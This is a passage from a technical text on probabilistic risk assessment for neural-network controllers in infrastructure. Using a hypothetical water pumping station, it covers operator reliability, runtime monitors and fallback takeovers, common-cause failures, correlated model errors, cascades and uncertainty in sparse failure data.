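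An analyst can still use DARE as an alarm. She would leave *r* out of the risk calculation and estimate *d* from how often the alarm catches wrong predictions in independent tests.

### Operators

An operator can stop the program and run the pumps by hand, so she is a barrier too, with her own probability of failure. Analysts estimate that probability using human reliability analysis.

The time available usually matters most. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated the probability that a control-room team has not yet found the cause of an abnormal event as 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten, 0.01 after twenty and 0.001 after thirty. At the pumping station, a pressure of 6 bar that rises by 0.5 bar per second reaches the relay's limit in four seconds, so the analyst should give the operator no credit for stopping it.

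If there is enough time, other conditions determine the number. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory published for the NRC in 2005, starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies each by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. Suppose a slow fault gives the station's operator enough time, but she is under high stress (a factor of 2), has a poor display (10) and has little practice (10 for the diagnosis). The product is 200, which would turn 0.01 into an impossible probability of 2. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable:

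0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67

The same calculation for the action, where the multiplier for little practice is only 3, gives a failure probability of 0.06. Overall, the operator fails about 73% of the time, compared with 1.1% under normal conditions. If she is the fallback and the monitor's *d* is 0.95, about 74% of unsafe commands get through instead of 6%.

These factors predate learned controllers and come largely from older methods and expert judgement. An operator who supervises a neural network also has to decide whether an unfamiliar command is wrong or merely unusual. The operators at Yokkaichi who asked to stop the program during its 35-day run faced that problem while the program was apparently working well.

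It is hard to keep operators in practice. With a *p* of 0.0015, the station's monitor would correctly hand over control about once in 14 years, so an operator might see two such events in her career. Adelard wants operators to be able to do the task by hand or with conventional tools. The station could schedule regular shifts under manual control, though this would waste some electricity.

An operator is a much better barrier against slow failures than against fast ones. If pressure swings are gradually cracking a pipe, an operator who checks a monthly chart of pump-speed changes has plenty of time to notice the swings.

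### Government guidance on oversight

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, including the UK and Australia. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

The guidance recommends that infrastructure companies limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. It also recommends failsafe mechanisms that return the plant to conventional automation or manual control at defined thresholds. Companies should log the AI's inputs and outputs, define a known good state to restore, and cover AI failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration,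 voltage or what they can hear and see.

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, that false alarms can distract operators, and that when AI controls equipment directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". At the pumping station, commands follow each other within seconds, so an operator can't approve each one. She could instead approve a new target pressure or a retrained network, and leave individual commands to an automatic monitor.

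The guidance contains no numbers for detection, takeover or human error. A company could follow all of it and still have a monitor that catches only half of all unsafe commands, so the analyst has to measure *d* and *t* herself.

### When a takeover doesn't help

Stopping the pumps is a safe response to high pressure unless a fire crew needs the water. Other plants can't be made safe by switching everything off. A transmission grid must continuously balance supply and demand, and a reactor core needs cooling long after shutdown. Their fallback controllers have to keep them running, sometimes with damaged equipment. If hydrants are open and the one remaining pump can't hold 4 bar at full speed, the fallback controller has no better command to replace one that the monitor rejects.

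Takeovers can also succeed on average but usually fail after an unsafe command. Suppose the station's fallback controller copes with every disturbance except open hydrants while a pump is out, when the pressure changes too fast for it. These cases make up 2% of disturbances, so tests that follow the operating profile show a 98% success rate. But two-thirds of the learned controller's unsafe commands arise in these cases, so only a third of the takeovers that follow an unsafe command succeed. The share of unsafe commands that get through is then 1 − 0.95 × 1/3, or about 68%. The permitted *p* falls from 0.034 to 0.003, barely above the limit without any monitor. Both *t* and *d* in the formula must therefore be conditional on an unsafe command. A pressure sensor shared by the controller and the monitor could reduce *d* in a similar way.

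Switching to the fallback controller can disturb the plant. If the learned controller is running the pumps at 1,200 rpm and the fallback controller starts at 1,500, the switch raises the pressure. Engineers can prevent most of this disturbance by having the idle fallback controller follow the actual pump speed, so that its first command matches that speed.

Another option is to blend the two commands and gradually shift the weight towards the fallback controller. Jäger and colleagues point out that the commands can then cancel out. If one controller commands 100 rpm more and the other 100 rpm less, an equal blend leaves the speed unchanged while the pressure keeps rising. If control switches back and forth, a minimum time between switches may be needed to let each disturbance die down.

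Unnecessary takeovers therefore add to the risk. If the monitor checks a command every ten seconds, about 3.15 million times a year, and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it causes about 32 unnecessary takeovers a year. If one takeover in 1,000 drives the pressure too high, these takeovers cause 32 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0000032 bursts a year, even with the relay and the relief valve in place. This is about a third of the city's limit.

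Staff may switch off a monitor that gives too many false alarms. With 32 false alarms a year and one correct alarm in 14 years, the station's staff would see about 440 false alarms for every correct one. They would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, and might turn the monitor off on busy days. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that its general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night.

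If the station's monitor is off a tenth of the time, the share of unsafe commands that gets through rises from 6% to 15%. A controller that only just met the requirement would then cause 2.6 times as many bursts as the city tolerates. CISA asks companies to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and making that comparison would reveal the problem before installation.

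Engineers can reduce false alarms by using a more accurate safe set or by requiring two rejections in a row, though the second method delays the takeover by ten seconds at this station. They can also wire the switch so that turning off the monitor puts the fallback controller in charge of the pumps. Staff who are tired of the alarms can still silence them, but the learned controller never runs without a monitor.

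## Failures that share a cause

At the pumping station, the analyst is most likely to be misled when she multiplies the probabilities. She multiplies 0.1 unsafe commands a year by a 0.01 chance that the relay fails and a 0.01 chance that the relief valve fails, and gets 0.00001 bursts a year, which is the city's limit. If one of these numbers is wrong by a factor of two, so is her answer. But if a single fault can both cause an unsafe command and disable the relay, most of the relay's protection is lost, and her answer may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

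### One sensor for two devices

Suppose the controller and the trip relay use the same pressure sensor, and a tenth of unsafe commands come from a false low reading. The controller then speeds up the pumps because the pressure seems too low, and the relay doesn't trip for the same reason. For the other nine-tenths of unsafe commands, the relay still fails once in 100 demands:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

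The relay therefore fails after 10.9% of unsafe commands, instead of 1%. With a *p* of 0.002, the burst frequency is

50 × 0.002 × 0.109 × 0.01 = 0.000109 a year,

or about 1.1 in 10,000, which is 11 times the city's limit. In the fault tree, *L* (a false low reading reaches the controller) and *S* (the relay's sensor reads too low) have become the same event. The cut set *LSV* shrinks to *LV*, so two faults can now burst the main where it used to take three.

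The relay's test records would not show the problem. A technician who tests the relay with a working sensor will still find that it fails once in 100 tries. That figure is correct for the test, but it doesn't measure how often the relay fails after an unsafe command.

A better relay would hardly help. One that failed only once in 1,000 tries would still miss 10.1% of unsafe commands, and the burst frequency would fall by just 7%. A better controller could meet the limit, but if a tenth of its errors still came from the sensor, *p* would have to fall to about 0.00018. Adding a second sensor would be much easier than showing this by the 3/*n* rule, which would take more than 16,000 disturbances without an error, or over 320 years of service.

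The relief valve still works because the water pushes directly against its spring. If the valve were electrically operated and took its signal from the shared sensor, a false reading would disable both barriers, and the main would burst about once a century, 1,000 times as often as the city tolerates.

### The beta factor

A common-cause failure requires a shared cause, such as a wrongly chosen spring, and something that exposes several components to it, such as a maintenance crew that fits the same type of spring to two valves. According to the NRC, the potential for such failures often adds substantially to the seriousness of a plant's shortcomings.

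The simplest model divides a component's failure probability *q* into two parts. A fraction *β* of its failures come from shared causes, which disable every component in the group, and the rest are independent. For two components, the probability that both fail is about

*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]²

Suppose the station has two relief valves, each with a *q* of 0.01, and *β* is 0.1. The chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 would give 1 in 10,000. A third valve would reduce the chance of total failure by only 7%, because the 0.001 term stays the same however many valves the engineers add.

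Values for such models come mostly from equipment records. The NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports from nuclear plants. Its results include alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that involve a particular number of components. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) cites an alpha factor of 0.0138 for two emergency diesel generators, so about one failure event in 72 involves both.

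Bui and colleagues argue that the records behind these values are sparse, generic and give little information about causes. They simulated one cause in detail, a fatigue crack in an oil-pipe coupling, and got an alpha factor of about 0.0023. The largest source of uncertainty was the chance of an imperfect repair, which mattered much more than the physics of the crack. But the coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded generator failures, so including the result lowered the overall alpha factor only from 0.0138 to 0.0136.

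These values of *β* don't apply to copies of a trained network. Two valves corrode at different speeds, so they usually fail at different times, but copies of a network have identical failure regions. Suppose the station runs three copies on three computers and follows the majority. If one computer crashes, the other two still form a majority. But if all three copies receive an input in the failure region, they all issue the same unsafe command, so *β* is 1 for these errors.

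If each copy has its own sensor, *β* depends on the shape of the failure region. Suppose two sensors differ by 0.05 bar. If the network responds wrongly over a range of readings 1 bar wide, whenever one copy's reading is in that range, the other's is too about 95% of the time. If the range is only 0.02 bar wide, the two copies never fail together. Equipment records contain no information about the width of that range.

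### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, engineers try to avoid identical errors by having several teams write programs from the same specification and letting the programs vote. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the method's appeal to the success of redundant hardware, but notes that physical wear tends to cause independent failures, while design faults may not.

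Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

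Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

In the published counts, a program failed on average about 700 times in the million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. Independence would predict about 0.4. If harm occurred only when both programs failed, adding the second program would therefore reduce harm by a factor of about 54, whereas multiplying their failure rates would predict a factor of nearly 2,000.

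About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults they examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, one condition required the program to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

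The experiment probably overstates how often a vote would go wrong. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was incorrect, so two programs that failed together may have given different wrong answers, which a comparison could catch. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem and say that N-version programming may still be useful. Some supporters of the method still criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

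Professional software can share errors too. Shorthill and colleagues recount that in 1990 the mathematics programs MACSYMA, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce produced the same incorrect results, even though different companies had written them in different programming languages.

### Separately trained models

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Whether those versions fail independently depends partly on whether the models that wrote them make the same mistakes.

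*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

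Older evidence comes from networks that process numerical inputs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to a picture, designed to make one image classifier fail, often also caused errors in classifiers that had a different structure or were trained on different pictures.

Neither study concerns industrial controllers, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on separately trained pump or valve controllers. Two networks for the pumping station would probably share errors simply because the engineers would train both in the same simulator. Both would inherit any error in the simulated pumps, and a different network structure would not correct it.

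### Idaho National Laboratory's method

Two plant systems with different jobs may also depend on the same equipment. In a digital reactor design that Shorthill and colleagues studied, one system shuts down the reactor and another starts the emergency cooling, but both use processors in the same rack. An analyst who treats the systems separately could miss a fault that disables both.

In their method, the analyst lists the inputs, software designs and functional requirements that components could share, then forms a group for every combination that includes at least one of each kind. With *n* items of one kind, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose at least one, and the number of groups is the product of these counts for the three kinds. For example, one input, two requirements and two designs give 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 groups.

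For each group, the analyst then estimates the fraction of failures that would affect every member. She grades the group's defences on seven points, including the similarity of inputs, the quality of testing and the safety culture, and adds up the corresponding scores. Input similarity has the largest weight. The weakest possible grades give a fraction of 0.76, and the strongest give about 0.0008.

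The lists are more useful than the scores for a learned controller. The station's controller and monitor have different jobs and designs, so most of the nine groups are empty, but the group with a common input includes both devices and directs the analyst to the pressure sensor. The scores fit less well because copies of a network with the same input share all their errors, but the highest possible score is 0.76. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have to remove unlikely groups, and leave the total failure probability of each group to future research.

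### One version at many sites

A risk assessment usually covers one plant, but a vendor may supply the same controller to many. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed the need for better guidance even on failures that affect several reactor units at one site.

Suppose 100 cities run identical pumping stations, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing its water because of a controller error. If the errors are independent, about one city loses its water every ten years, and its neighbours can send tankers. Suppose instead that the vendor sends all 100 stations one update a year, and one update in 1,000 disables them all. An average of 0.1 cities a year still lose their water, but all 100 now lose it at once, so no neighbour can help. Assessing each city separately would not reveal this difference, because each city's risk is the same in both cases.

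On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

An advantage of using the same frozen network at every station is that evidence accumulates faster. A single station needs 30 years to collect 1,500 disturbances, while 100 stations need less than four months. If one storm disturbs many stations at once, the evidence is weaker than 1,500 independent disturbances would provide, but it could still reveal an error decades earlier.

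### The Blue Cut fire

Solar power plants in California provide a precedent from conventional software. Their inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, disconnect when the grid's frequency or voltage seems unsafe. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the case in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

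On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 faults on transmission lines in southern California. At 11:45, two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited, and protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as designed. Solar generation fell by 1,178 megawatts, even though the fault had not cut off any solar plant.

About 700 megawatts of the loss came from a measurement error. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and inverters across the region calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 hertz, a level at which they were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz. When manufacturers replayed the recorded wave into their inverters, one model reproduced the error. About 450 megawatts more was lost because inverters temporarily stopped supplying current when the voltage dropped, as most installed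 inverters were set to do.

The 57-hertz setting also had a common source, a table in NERC's standard with the words "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. The table was meant to show when a plant was allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers thought it required plants to disconnect. In the Idaho method's terms, the inverters shared an input, a design and a functional requirement.

The grid recovered in about seven minutes, but the local operators had identified 11 similar losses by May 2017, ranging from 30 to 1,178 megawatts. A simulation found that one fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to low voltage. Some inverters had measured the frequency incorrectly, and their manufacturer agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting at low frequency. The delay would keep the same error from disconnecting them again.

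In May 2021, a fault in Texas led to the loss of more than 1,100 megawatts at inverter-based plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC (2021). NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes another widespread loss in Utah. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 megawatts in spring 2024.

Engineers could at least find the 57-hertz setting and change it. If thousands of copies of a neural network had caused the disconnection instead, there might have been no single setting to change, and the engineers would have had to retrain the network and then check what else was different.

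### Cascades and heavy tails

Failures can also spread from one component to the next without a common fault. When a transmission line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. On 14 August 2003, such a cascade began in Ohio, where alarm software had stopped working and lines had sagged into trees. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

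Learned controllers could make a cascade more likely if one failure puts others in situations they rarely met in training. Suppose two pumping stations supply one city and use the same controller. When one station stops, the other faces conditions equivalent to open hydrants and a pump out of service. The controller fails 5% of the time in those conditions, compared with 0.15% across all disturbances, so the first station's failure makes the second about 33 times as likely to fail.

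Because a small fault can either stop early or keep spreading, blackouts vary enormously in size. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman analysed 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Among those that affected at least 230,000 customers, the sizes were consistent with a power law, in which the share larger than *x* is approximately

(230,000/*x*)^1.3

This distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme events are much more common than under an exponential distribution. The table compares the two distributions, with the same minimum and the same average of about 1 million customers.

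| Share of blackouts that are larger | Size under the power law | Size under an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.39 million | 0.76 million |
| 1 in 100 | 7.9 million | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47 million | 5.5 million |

Under the power law, the largest 1% of blackouts account for about 35% of all affected customers. A record of 50 blackouts has about a 60% chance of containing none of these, in which case its average will probably be too low. The average is also a poor guide to the worst case, since even a 1-in-1,000 blackout is nearly 50 times larger. The exact figures are uncertain because 211 events are too few to rule out other curves, and because no blackout can affect more customers than the grid serves.

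Analysts can describe the tail directly with average value-at-risk, which is the expected size of an event that falls among the worst, for example the worst 1%. For the power law above, this is about 34 million customers. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, but its formulas for how one failure raises the risk of another assume that deviations follow a bell curve. An analyst could therefore use the measure for blackouts but not those formulas.

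### Different sensors, methods and update dates

The shared sensor at the pumping station has the simplest remedy, which is to give the relay its own sensor. If the two sensors fail independently, the relay's failure probability returns to 1%. But two sensors of the same model on the same pipe can both freeze or clog with silt. If the relay's sensor is also wrong in 5% of the cases where the controller's sensor reads too low, the relay fails after 1.5% of unsafe commands, and the burst frequency is 1.5 times the limit. A mechanical pressure switch at another point on the main would share fewer weaknesses with the controller's sensor.

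Using different methods helps for the same reason. A monitor that applies a formula for the pressure avoids gaps in a network's training data, but errors in the specification still affect it, so it may accept the slow pressure swings. Errors in the simulator may also affect it if the engineers took the pump response times it uses from the simulator instead of measuring them at the plant.

Adding different components also has drawbacks. Bao and colleagues call diversity the main defence against common-cause failure, but warn that it makes a system more complex, can introduce errors and may not cover every source of failure. If the 100 cities split their orders evenly between two vendors, one bad update would stop at most 50 stations. But each version would collect test evidence half as fast, and the vendors might train their networks on the same public data or misread a standard in the same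 way. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the subjective arguments for independence between versions too weak to justify assuming it.

Staged updates limit how many sites a new error can reach. The vendor might install a new network at ten of the 100 stations and wait a month. If the network mishandles every open hydrant, the error will appear within days. But the ten stations will meet only about 42 disturbances in that month, so a network with a *p* of 0.01, five times the permitted value, has about a two in three chance of handling them all without an error. Waiting a year would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the other 90 stations would run the old version for that year, including any faults the update was meant to fix. Even a year may be too short for an error that only a rare regional storm triggers,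 and such a storm could disturb all 100 stations on the same day.

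## Estimating risk when failure data are few or poorly described

How much a vendor can learn from running one network at 100 pumping stations depends on what the stations write down.

### Sparse data and poorly described data

Suppose a controller has met 100 disturbances and issued one unsafe command. The obvious estimate of *p* is 0.01, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.0003 to 0.054. The city needs a *p* of at most 0.002, which lies inside that interval. The interval shows that the data are too sparse to determine whether the controller meets the city's requirement.

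A second vendor understates its controller's failure rate. It reports 20 unsafe commands in 20,000 disturbances, from 100 stations over four years. The resulting estimate is 0.001 per disturbance, with an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0015, which makes the controller seem to pass. The vendor assumed 50 disturbances a year at each station instead of counting them, and the true average was 20. Operators reported only the unsafe commands that stopped the pumps, which were half of the total. The vendor also retrained the network after two years, and all the unsafe commands came from the new version.

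| Correction | Unsafe commands | Disturbances | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20,000 | 0.001 |
| Use the true number of disturbances | 20 | 8,000 | 0.0025 |
| Add the unreported errors | 40 | 8,000 | 0.005 |
| Keep only the current version | 40 | 4,000 | 0.01 |

The current controller is five times worse than the city allows, but more records of the same kind would not show this. After another four years, the vendor would report about 60 unsafe commands in 40,000 disturbances, and the interval would run from 0.0011 to 0.0019, still entirely below the limit.

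Guessing at the causes of errors can also lead to the wrong repair. If technicians blame a quarter of the errors on an old pressure sensor without testing it, the analyst will move those errors from the network's part of the fault tree to *L*, the false low reading. The station will then replace the sensor, but the network will keep making the same errors.

The NRC describes a similar problem with ordinary equipment, where a maintenance record doesn't always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from doing its job. For digital control systems in nuclear plants, operating experience is limited and engineers also classify failure modes inconsistently, according to Liu, Ma and Lane's *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

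### Public incident records in 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, consists mostly of press reports about harm or near harm in which an AI system may have played a part. Its entries usually name the developer, the user and the people affected, but outsiders often have to infer what went wrong. One of the database's classification schemes therefore separates "known" technical failures from "potential" ones.

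Infrastructure operators report to their own regulators. American electric utilities file disturbance reports with the Department of Energy. The department's public summaries list the date, area, type of event, power lost and number of customers affected. Nuclear operators file event reports with the NRC, and federal rules require these to include the failure mode and cause, if known, and the make and model of each failed component.

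| Record | Number of demands | Software version | Near misses | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No | Rarely | Eligible, but the press seldom covers them | Often inferred |
| US electric disturbance reports | No | No | Mainly threats and attempted attacks | Broad category, such as weather |
| US nuclear event reports | No | Not a required field | Only above a reporting threshold | Required, if known |

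The nuclear reports are by far the best of the three, and analysts can combine them with separate industry data on how often pumps and valves start. No comparable count exists for learned controllers, so a hundred entries about AI in water systems could mean that the controllers are dangerous, that they are common, or that journalists are reporting on them more.

A plant could fix most of this itself at little cost. The control computer already has the start time of each disturbance, the name of the weights file in use and the command it sent. Saving all three for every disturbance, including those where nothing went wrong, would have prevented the second vendor's first and last errors. Unreported errors would remain, because someone still has to decide which commands were unsafe.

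### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009) separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The event tree already represents randomness, such as whether a relay fails on a given night. The guidance divides uncertainty due to lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. As of August 2026, the latest version was a 2017 revision.

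Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the model, such as the relay's 0.01. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. They have to take care when two components share one estimate. Suppose the station has two relief valves of the same make, and the analyst thinks their failure probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is 0.01, and squaring it gives a 0.0001 chance that both fail. But if the true value is 0.019 for one valve, it is 0.019 for the other as well:

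(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181

The answer is 81% higher, even though neither valve's failure makes the other's more likely. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

Model uncertainty arises when analysts can model something in several ways and disagree about which is right. The NRC gives digital control as an example because nobody fully understands how it fails. At the pumping station, an analyst might treat each disturbance as an independent draw from the operating profile, or assume that one error makes the next more likely. Analysts usually choose one model and then check how much the result changes under the others.

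Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis has left out accident sequences that matter. Analysts can put an upper bound on the risk from deliberate omissions, such as the lack of an earthquake study, but not on the risk from sequences nobody has thought of. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins, which means building the plant stronger than the calculation requires.

A sparse log mainly adds parameter uncertainty, which the interval shows. The second vendor's interval reflects only the parameter uncertainty that comes from having seen 20 errors instead of 2,000. It does not account for the wrong count, the missing reports or the mixed versions. NRC staff acknowledge that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is blurred, and that analysts rarely treat model or completeness uncertainty as formally as parameter uncertainty.

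### Experts who take a test first

When there are too few failure records, analysts ask experts for estimates. NUREG-1855 offers no guidance on how to collect these estimates and refers readers to older reports. The best-known method for checking the experts comes from Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert first answers questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The expert should believe there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

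With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 true value below her low figure, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least as far from that pattern by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while one with 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges are much too narrow, scores about 0.0001. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so the second expert has almost no influence on the result. Such overconfidence is common among experts in published studies.

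The test questions need known answers, so they concern past events. An expert who predicts valve failures well may judge neural networks poorly, and the analyst has no set of past network failures to test her on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that people have trouble telling one low probability from another. An expert who estimates 1 in 1,000 may be just as comfortable with 1 in 100,000. A pumping station's controller would barely pass at the first figure, but at the second it could lose half its protection without anyone worrying.

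### Intervals and bands

An analyst who doesn't trust a single number can use a range and carry both ends through the calculation. For the second vendor's log, she might accept only that there were between 5,000 and 20,000 disturbances and that operators reported between 30% and 100% of the errors. *p* then lies between 20/20,000 and 67/5,000, or 0.001 and 0.013. This range contains the true value of 0.01, but she was lucky, because she made no allowance for the retraining.

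Ranges multiply quickly. Suppose *p* is between 0.0005 and 0.01, and the relay and the relief valve each fail in 0.5% to 2% of cases. The burst frequency is then between

50 × 0.0005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0000006 a year and

50 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002 a year.

The second figure is 320 times the first, and the city's limit of 0.00001 lies between them. Both figures depend on the barriers failing independently. Probability bounds analysis, a formal version of the method, can drop that assumption. If two barriers each fail in 2% of cases and nothing more is known about them, they could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 2% of cases. Without the assumption of independence, the upper figure for the station rises to 0.01, or one burst a century.

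A city council can't approve or reject a plant based on such a result. Engineers can still use the calculation to decide where to spend money, since *p* contributes a factor of 20 to the spread and each barrier only a factor of 4. An interval is also only as reliable as its endpoints. If the analyst had never doubted the vendor's count of disturbances, her range would have been narrow and wrong, as the vendor's was.

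Wisakanto and colleagues have all assessors use the same standard ranges. Their framework adapts PRA to general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, and covers harm to society as well as to equipment. Assessors trace a path from a property of the system to a harm, estimate the likelihood of each step, and assign the whole path one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The seven levels in between span 11 orders of magnitude, so some are wider than tenfold. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk score from 0 to 9.

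Bands discourage false precision, and they can separate a failure that happens once in 100 demands from one that happens once in a million. But they are too coarse for the pumping station's decision, because a *p* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 could mean anywhere from half to five times the number of bursts the city tolerates.

Under the framework, assessors who disagree compare their reasons, estimate again and keep the highest figure. This guards against underestimating the risk of a single path. But the final report card also shows only the highest score among the paths, whereas a PRA would add them up. If two hundred small failure modes together exceeded the city's limit, like those the station's analyst once excluded, the card would still show only the highest of their individual scores.

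Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate, that two teams may not reproduce each other's results exactly, and that the worked examples in the tool may anchor assessors to familiar risks. When they described the tool, it was a spreadsheet in an early test version. Its most transferable feature is the log, in which assessors must record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the estimate would change if an assumption were false. The second vendor would have had to record that its figure of 50 disturbances a year was an assumption.

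### Estimating failures from the way people wrote the software

Idaho National Laboratory's BAHAMAS (Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software) requires no failure data about the program. It uses human reliability analysis (HRA) on the premise that software defects begin as human mistakes. Bao and colleagues intend it for programs with few test results and use a separate method, ORCAS, for programs with many.

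Shorthill and colleagues explain the calculation. The analyst lists the tasks in each stage of development and gives each a probability of human error from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for control rooms. A task in which somebody could leave something out or put something wrong in gets 0.006. The sum over the tasks is the chance that the stage introduces a defect. Reviews then reduce that chance by a factor of

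e^(−4 × coverage × reviews)

where coverage is the share of recommended checks that reviewers made, and reviews is the average number of reviews per task. Past defect records divide what is left into eight types, such as algorithm and timing errors. A second table gives the share of each type that leads to each kind of unsafe control action. About half of timing defects, for instance, produce a command at the wrong time.

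Suppose one stage of the station's software has five such tasks, so the chance of a defect is 0.03. A single review reduces it to 0.0005 if it covers every check, but only to 0.004 if it covers half of them. The permitted *p* of 0.002 lies between the two, so whether the stage meets the limit depends on the review's coverage and on the 4 in the exponent. Shorthill and colleagues chose the exponential form themselves. Doubt about this choice is model uncertainty in the NRC's sense, and they note that it does not appear in the method's results.

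BAHAMAS also borrows its inputs. No human reliability method exists for software development, so it treats defining a project as if it were diagnosing an abnormal event in a control room within an hour. For two of the eight defect types, the table gives each of the four unsafe actions a share of 0.25, plus or minus 0.25, which conveys no information. The method also assumes that every remaining defect causes a failure. The IBM faults that each showed up once in 5,000 years suggest this is far too pessimistic for ordinary programs. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) says the method needs further verification and work on its uncertainties.

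For a learned controller, BAHAMAS leaves out the main source of error. An analyst could apply it to the people who wrote the simulator, the reward and the training code. But the weights come from training, and a team that makes no mistakes can still train a network that mishandles open hydrants while a pump is out. The calculation would then measure the quality of the project and provide little information about *p*.

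### Six models of one plant

Every method involves choices, and one way to measure their effect is to have several teams model the same system. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) did this in its DIGMAP project, which it approved in 2017 and reported in *Digital I&C PSA* (2024). "PSA" stands for probabilistic safety assessment, the European term for PRA, and "I&C" for instrumentation and control. Six organisations each modelled the digital safety systems in the same simplified nuclear plant.

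DIGMAP began because the industry had no agreed way to model such systems, so models from different organisations were hard to compare. Specialists can usually explain why two models differ, but a regulator who receives both may reasonably trust neither. All six teams worked from the same written description, so DIGMAP could show differences in modelling but not those that arise when teams must find out for themselves how a plant works. A progress report by NEA (2025) still listed a successor project, DIGMORE, as upcoming.

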